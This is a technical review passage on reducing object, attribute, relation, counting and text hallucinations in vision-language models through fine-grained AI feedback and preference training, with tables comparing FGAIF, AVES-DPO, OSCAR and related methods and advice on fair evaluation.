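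A blank sign has no printed characters, so CER is undefined. The measure for blank signs is the false-reading rate, the share of them on which the model reports text. It has to be reported with the share of readable signs that the model calls blank. If the false-reading rate falls while the other share rises, the model may only have become more cautious.

The same words should appear in both tests, because longer words are rewritten more often. Cheng and colleagues found rewriting in 14% of cases for words of four or five letters and in 45% for words of ten or more. Swapping a lowercase l for an i is a poor edit, since the letters look alike and a model could simply misread them. As with other kinds of error, each version needs about 300 signs to detect a moderate fall in errors.

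To test illegible text, the tester can cover some letters completely and ask the model to transcribe the text with a question mark for each covered letter. Any letter the model supplies for a covered one counts as a false reading, even if it completes the word correctly. When the model misreads a legible sign, the tester should crop and enlarge the sign and ask again. If the model now copies MMOTEL correctly, the letters were readable and the surroundings or the size of the text caused the error. If it still answers MOTEL, covering one letter at a time can show whether its answer depends on the printed letters.

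## Add the missing error types to the feedback

When a trained model still gets colours, positions or counts wrong, the direct remedy is to add feedback that covers those errors. Several methods already do this for attributes and relations, with some success. For counts and text, the evidence is better for training on known answers than on another model's judgements.

### Separate rewards for three kinds of error

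FGAIF, the method of Jing and Du, penalises existence, attribute and relation errors separately:

1. LLaVA 7B, the original 2023 model, describes COCO photographs in detail.
2. The pipeline cuts each description into sub-sentences, and ChatGPT lists the existence, attribute and relation facts in each one.
3. LLaVA-1.5 checks every fact against the image. A sub-sentence with at least one wrong attribute gets an attribute-error label, and the other two kinds work the same way.
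4. Three reward models, one for each kind of error, learn to predict these labels from 3,500 examples.
5. LLaVA 7B then trains on 14,000 examples with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a form of reinforcement learning that limits how far each update can move the model.

At the end of each sub-sentence, the model receives a weighted sum of the three penalties:

$$\text{reward} = -(w_{\text{obj}}\,r_{\text{obj}} + w_{\text{att}}\,r_{\text{att}} + w_{\text{rel}}\,r_{\text{rel}})$$

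Each $r$ is the reward model's score for one kind of error, and each $w$ is the weight given to that kind. Suppose $r$ is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and all the weights are 1. "Two red buses stand to the left of a shop" gets a reward of −2, because the colour and the position are wrong. Correcting only the colour raises the reward to −1.

The feedback may not penalize a wrong number of buses. One example in ChatGPT's prompt reduces "several cows" to the fact "There are cows", with no attribute listed. If ChatGPT treats "two buses" the same way, LLaVA-1.5 never checks the number.

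Jing and Du grouped the MMHal-Bench questions by type. The table shows the average rating GPT-4 gave the answers for each type, on a scale from 0 to 6. It includes LLaVA-RLHF, a version of LLaVA trained on human preferences, for comparison.

| Question type | Questions | LLaVA 7B | LLaVA-RLHF 7B | FGAIF 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object existence | 12 | 0.00 | 1.83 | 3.58 |
| Attribute, including counting | 24 | 1.25 | 2.42 | 3.21 |
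| Relation | 12 | 2.00 | 2.25 | 3.33 |

All three types improved, but the base model was very weak. It answered yes to 99% of POPE's questions, which explains its score of 0.00 on questions about absent objects. The relation gain is also small in absolute terms, since an increase from 2 to 6 correct answers would produce it.

The comparison also overstates the effect of the feedback. Without reinforcement learning, Jing and Du's model already had a CHAIRi of 4.8%, compared with 9.1% for LLaVA 7B and 3.9% for the full method. So 4.3 points of the 5.2-point drop came from something other than the feedback, probably an earlier round of fine-tuning. FGAIF's captions were also less than a third as long as LLaVA 7B's, and the paper doesn't report coverage.

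The feedback lowered CHAIRi by 19% compared with the version without reinforcement learning. The share of wrong facts on FaithScore, which covers all three kinds of error, also fell by 19%, from 10.9% to 8.8%. One would hope for this result from broad feedback. However, FaithScore splits and checks claims much as the training feedback does, so the model may have learned to satisfy that kind of check.

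### What happens without one of the rewards

Jing and Du also removed each reward in turn:

| Rewards used in training | CHAIRi | POPE F1 | Hallucinated answers on MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 3.9% | 83.4% | 36% |
| No attribute reward | 4.1% | 82.4% | 45% |
| No relation reward | 4.2% | 82.6% | 44% |
| No object reward | 4.7% | 81.5% | 56% |
| One general reward | 4.7% | 81.4% | 60% |
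| No feedback training | 4.8% | 81.0% | 67% |

Without FGAIF's object reward, CHAIRi was almost as high as with no feedback training, so feedback on attributes and relations did little to reduce invented objects. In contrast, Xu and colleagues found that with HD-DPO, training on attribute errors reduced invented objects almost as much as training on object errors. The results may differ because HD-DPO's corrected descriptions can remove an invented object along with a wrong colour, whereas FGAIF's attribute reward penalises only the colour.

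Removing the attribute reward barely changed CHAIRi, but it raised the number of MMHal-Bench answers containing a hallucination from 35 to 43 out of 96. Testing only with CHAIR would not have revealed this increase. Still, the object and relation rewards alone achieved most of the improvement, reducing the number from 64 with no feedback training to 43.

Removing the object reward led to 54 faulty answers on MMHal-Bench, 19 more than with all three rewards. Only 12 of the benchmark's questions ask about absent objects, so at least seven of the extra faulty answers must come from other question types. This hints that object feedback also reduces other kinds of error. But MMHal-Bench sorts questions rather than errors, and an answer about a whole scene can be faulty because it invents an object.

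Scores by question type for each version would help settle this, but the paper gives them only for the full method. It also has no version trained with the object reward alone, which would test whether gains on objects transfer to other error types. Removing a reward weakens the total penalty, so part of each drop in performance may come from weaker training rather than from the missing error type.

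### Training on each kind of error separately

The *FINER* experiment comes closer to that test, although its preference pairs come from edited captions rather than AI judgements of the model's answers. Training InternVL-3.5-8B on object pairs alone improved its attribute score almost as much as attribute pairs did. The relation scores from the same experiment look different:

| Training pairs | Relation questions, both versions right |
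|---|---|
| None | 49.8% |
| Objects only | 54.2% |
| Attributes only | 56.8% |
| Relations only | 66.7% |
| All types | 64.1% |

With the same number of pairs, object training produced only about a quarter of the gain from relation training. Mixing all types did little harm, whereas training on relations alone lowered the object score by 5 points. Adding the missing type to the existing feedback is therefore safer than training on it separately.

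The pairs also need both true and false statements. When Xiao, Kim and colleagues trained only on questions with a false detail, the relation score rose by 2.6 points. With both true and false questions, it rose by 14.3. The difference was much smaller for objects, where the score rose by 1.6 points with only false questions and 2.3 with both.

These gains may not extend far beyond the benchmark's format. On AMBER's relation questions, training on all types raised LLaVA-1.6's accuracy from 58.7% to 78.8%, but the three newer models' accuracy changed by only −0.4 to +1.5 points. TextVQA accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points on any of the four models, so broader feedback on objects, attributes and relations had no visible effect on how well they read text in images.

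### Letting the model correct its own descriptions

Lim, Yun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Aligning with Your Own Voice* that existing preference data and training objectives focus too much on whether objects are present. Their method, AVES-DPO, also checks attributes and relations, and it has the model being trained write the corrections.

A parser first turns each description into a list of objects, attributes and relations. Two object detectors look for each object, and if they disagree, two Qwen3-VL models decide. The same two models then check the attributes and relations of the objects that passed. A verdict counts only if both models agree.

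The trained model rewrites its description using these verdicts, then adds details it had left out. The new version goes through the same checks, and the pipeline discards it if it still fails after several attempts. The corrected description serves as the preferred answer and the original as the rejected one. About 5,200 pairs were enough to train LLaVA-1.5-7B, and 4,600 were enough for the 13B model.

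GPT-4o compared the two answers in 500 of these pairs and preferred the corrected one 88% of the time on objects, 87% on attributes and 85% on relations. By that measure, the feedback is about equally good for all three.

For the 7B model, the pipeline checked 19,610 objects but only 2,562 attributes and 897 relations, so 85% of the checks still concerned objects. Its vocabulary has 148 objects, 38 attributes and 17 relations, but no numbers or text. The pipeline also excludes scenes with several objects of the same class, so it would rule out the photograph of three buses.

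The table gives accuracy on AMBER's yes/no questions. SENTINEL, whose feedback covers only objects, is a useful comparison.

| Question type | 7B base | 7B SENTINEL | 7B AVES-DPO | 13B base | 13B SENTINEL | 13B AVES-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | 87.4% | 91.4% | 90.6% | 83.8% | 85.5% | 82.6% |
| State | 75.3% | 77.4% | 79.1% | 80.0% | 79.9% | 76.0% |
| Number | 80.7% | 82.9% | 81.0% | 84.8% | 86.1% | 84.8% |
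| Action | 84.2% | 87.6% | 87.0% | 85.7% | 85.5% | 87.8% |
| Relation | 58.5% | 48.7% | 66.6% | 63.0% | 65.6% | 77.5% |

With SENTINEL's object-only feedback, the 7B model made 32% fewer existence errors but 24% more relation errors. AVES-DPO improved relation scores at both model sizes, to 66.6% and 77.5%. The right answer to about 59% of the relation questions is "yes", so a model that always said yes would match the 7B base model but score below both AVES-DPO models. This is fairly good evidence that AVES-DPO improves relations, at least on AMBER's questions about direct contact. It doesn't prove that the relation labels caused the improvement, because SENTINEL also differs in its data and in how it builds pairs, and the AVES-DPO paper has no run without the relation labels.

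The 7B model improved overall, but the calculation used earlier for RLAIF-V suggests that it also answered "no" more often on AMBER, up from about 58% of the time to 69%. It wrongly affirmed about half as many false statements as before, but wrongly denied about 30% of true ones, up from 20%.

Counting, which the feedback did not cover, did not clearly improve. Accuracy on number questions barely changed for either model size. The count score on MME fell from 158.3 to 153.3 for the 7B model and from 153.3 to 140.0 for the 13B model. The 7B model's counting score on MMHal-Bench also fell, from 2.33 to 0.83, but that score is based on only 12 questions.

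The 13B model got worse at several other tasks, with its MME score falling from 120 to 100 for position, from 170 to 155 for colour and from 132.5 to 72.5 for text. MME adds the percentage of correct answers to the percentage of images with both questions answered correctly, so random guessing would score about 75. Lim and colleagues suggest that the model became more conservative and relied less on general knowledge. That may explain why it identified fewer celebrities, but reading printed text doesn't depend on general knowledge.

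The step that adds missing details also failed to preserve coverage. The share of the 7B model's captions with an invented object fell from 51.4% to 12.2%, but its coverage on AMBER fell from 50.5% to 40.8%. Increasing the data to 10,900 pairs lowered the share of captions with an invented object only slightly further, to 10.6%, and reduced coverage to 37.8%.

### What the labeller cannot see

A labeller that cannot count cannot teach counting, and adding "check the numbers" to its prompt doesn't change that.

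A labeller can also be accurate on ordinary images but inaccurate on unusual ones. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) tested Qwen3-VL 32B on spatial relations. The model was right 83.2% of the time when objects had their usual arrangement, but only 41.2% when they did not. AVES-DPO uses a model of this type to check relations. If that model accepts the usual arrangement regardless of the image, training will strengthen the bias towards usual arrangements that it is meant to reduce.

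Requiring two labellers to agree helps only if they make different mistakes. If each accepts 20% of wrong claims and their errors are independent, both will accept only 4% of them, but if they accept the same wrong claims, the rate stays at 20%. AVES-DPO checks attributes and relations with two Qwen3-VL models, so their agreement is probably weaker evidence than agreement between models from different developers.

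### What the trained model cannot see

Even a perfect labeller can't teach a model a distinction that is missing from its visual input. Suppose the image encoder produces the same features for seven buses as for eight, and 60% of the training photographs show seven and the rest show eight. The model must give the same answer, or the same mix of answers, to both. Correct feedback favours "seven" more often, so the model learns to say "seven" every time. Its accuracy rises to 60% on similar photographs, but it would score only 50% on a test with equal numbers of each, because it still can't tell them apart.

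Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, argue that descriptions from a stronger model cause a similar problem. The stronger model mentions small objects and fine details that the weaker one can't detect, so the weaker one learns to guess. To test this, they fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on 10,000 descriptions from different sources and measured hallucination in its AMBER captions:

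| Source of the descriptions | Wrong object mentions | Captions with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 7.6% | 31.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 9.2% | 62.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B itself | 7.5% | 30.6% |
| Selected by their method | 4.5% | 15.4% |

Copying the stronger model doubled the share of captions with a hallucination but raised the rate per object mention by only about a fifth. Much of the doubling could therefore come from longer captions that mention more objects, though the comparison doesn't include caption length or coverage. Longer captions can't explain why F1 on POPE also fell, and fell further with more data.

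This experiment concerns copying a stronger model's answers rather than learning from its judgments. In RLAIF-V, the trained model writes both answers and the labeller only chooses between them, so the labeller can't add a detail that neither answer mentions, though it can still reward a lucky guess. It therefore seems better, when possible, to let the trained model write the answers and use the stronger model to judge them.

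Lim and colleagues found a similar result. Training LLaVA-1.5-7B on GPT-4V's corrections lowered the share of its captions with an invented object only to 38.4%, while training on its own corrections lowered it to 12.2%. They don't report coverage for the GPT-4V version either, so some of the gap may be because the model trained on its own corrections describes less of the image.

### What online self-calibration adds

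Chen, Yang and colleagues' own method, OSCAR, builds new training pairs from the current model in each of three rounds. It relies on the fact that a model can often reject an object it has just invented. When they asked LLaVA-1.5-7B whether each invented object in its captions was present, and removed those it said were absent, CHAIRi fell from 14.3% to 9.3%. They did not ask about the real objects, so the experiment doesn't show how many of those the model would also have rejected.

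OSCAR explores several possible continuations of a description, one sentence at a time. The model checks whether each sentence mentions an object that isn't in the image. The pipeline then completes the description and gives it a quality score, but sets that score to zero if the description names a COCO object missing from the image's annotations. It uses these scores to choose the preferred and rejected descriptions for DPO.

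After three rounds, the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions with an invented object had fallen from 49.0% to 27.6%, and coverage on AMBER had fallen from 49.6% to 45.7%. Accuracy on AMBER's yes/no questions rose from 72.2% to 75.8%, but the paper doesn't break this down by question type.

OSCAR can keep training data within what the model can see, but it doesn't add any of the missing error types, because both of its checks concern objects. It also depends on human annotations from COCO. One could replace the question about absent objects with one about colours or numbers, but the model may not judge those as well.

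### When the information is there but the model does not use it

A model can count poorly even when its visual input is adequate. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), a 27B model had to give the exact number of parts of each colour in a 3D object. Fine-tuning only the language model on 800 similar examples raised accuracy from 3.0% to 68.6%, so the image features must already have contained much of the information.

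Better counts did not automatically improve answers to related questions. On one set of these questions, the model was right 35.0% of the time when it worked from the image, but 74.2% when it received its own counts as text. If better counting can fail to improve answers that depend on the counts, it's unsurprising that better object recognition often fails to improve counting.

This suggests a small test to run before building a large feedback pipeline. Developers can fine-tune the model on a few hundred images with known answers for the weak error type, and then test it on new images with a different mix of answers. A clear gain means the model gets enough information from the image for feedback to help. If there is no gain, the cropping test can show whether resolution is the problem.

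### Choosing between the options

| Option | Evidence | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| More error types in the labels | Good for relations on some tests, mixed for attributes, little for counts or text | Several labelling models, and a check of each on every error type | Repeats the labeller's mistakes |
| Balanced true and false statements | Clear gains on attributes and relations in four models, much smaller on outside tests | Detailed captions, a text model to edit them and up to 160,000 pairs | False details may differ from the model's real errors |
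| Object detectors or text readers | Gains of 6 to 8 points on counting in four of five models | An extra model for every image, in training or in use | Errors and fixed vocabularies |
| Better visual input | Large gains from cropping for some text and small details | More computation per image, or retraining the encoder | No help when the model already has the detail |

Labelling more error types can take a lot of compute. FGAIF needs three reward models, each based on a 13B model, and its training ran on four 80 GB A100 GPUs. AVES-DPO trained on a single GPU, but it needs two detectors and two models of 30B or more to create its preference pairs.

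Adding judges to check the feedback doesn't always improve the result. Alqahtani and colleagues started with 8,386 pairs whose feedback covered objects, attributes and relations, and had Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and GPT-4o-mini check them. With a basic prompt, at least one judge approved 93% of the pairs. Adding two examples to the prompt lowered that to 85%. The stricter prompt led to more repaired pairs, but 40.3% of the trained model's descriptions contained an invented object, compared with 37.7% for standard DPO without judges. The study doesn't report scores by error type, so we can't tell whether covering attributes and relations reduced errors in either.

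For text and counts, known answers are usually a better first choice than a judge, because a program can check the model's output against them, as with the KIE-HVQA reward. *ViCrit* (2025) extends this idea to descriptions by inserting an error into a detailed caption and rewarding the model for finding the altered words, which a program can check exactly. The same method could cover counts and text by changing "three" to "two" or MILL to HILL. *ViCrit* reports gains across a range of benchmarks, but it trains the model to find errors in an existing caption, which is a different task from writing a correct one.

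Detectors are most useful for counts and simple positions, because their boxes show where each object is. GroundCount, the source of the counting result in the table, runs its detector every time the model answers. Using the detector only to label training data would avoid that extra computation, but it is unknown how much of the gain would remain.

The fairest test of any of these options uses two training runs that start from the same model and have the same number of pairs. One run gets feedback only on objects, and the other replaces some of those pairs with pairs about the missing error type. Both models then answer the same questions about objects, attributes, relations, counts and text, and describe the same images to compare coverage. If the second model makes fewer errors of the added type at equal coverage, the added feedback has helped. The tests should include error types that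 neither model was trained on, since AVES-DPO's 13B model improved on relations while its text reading fell to chance.
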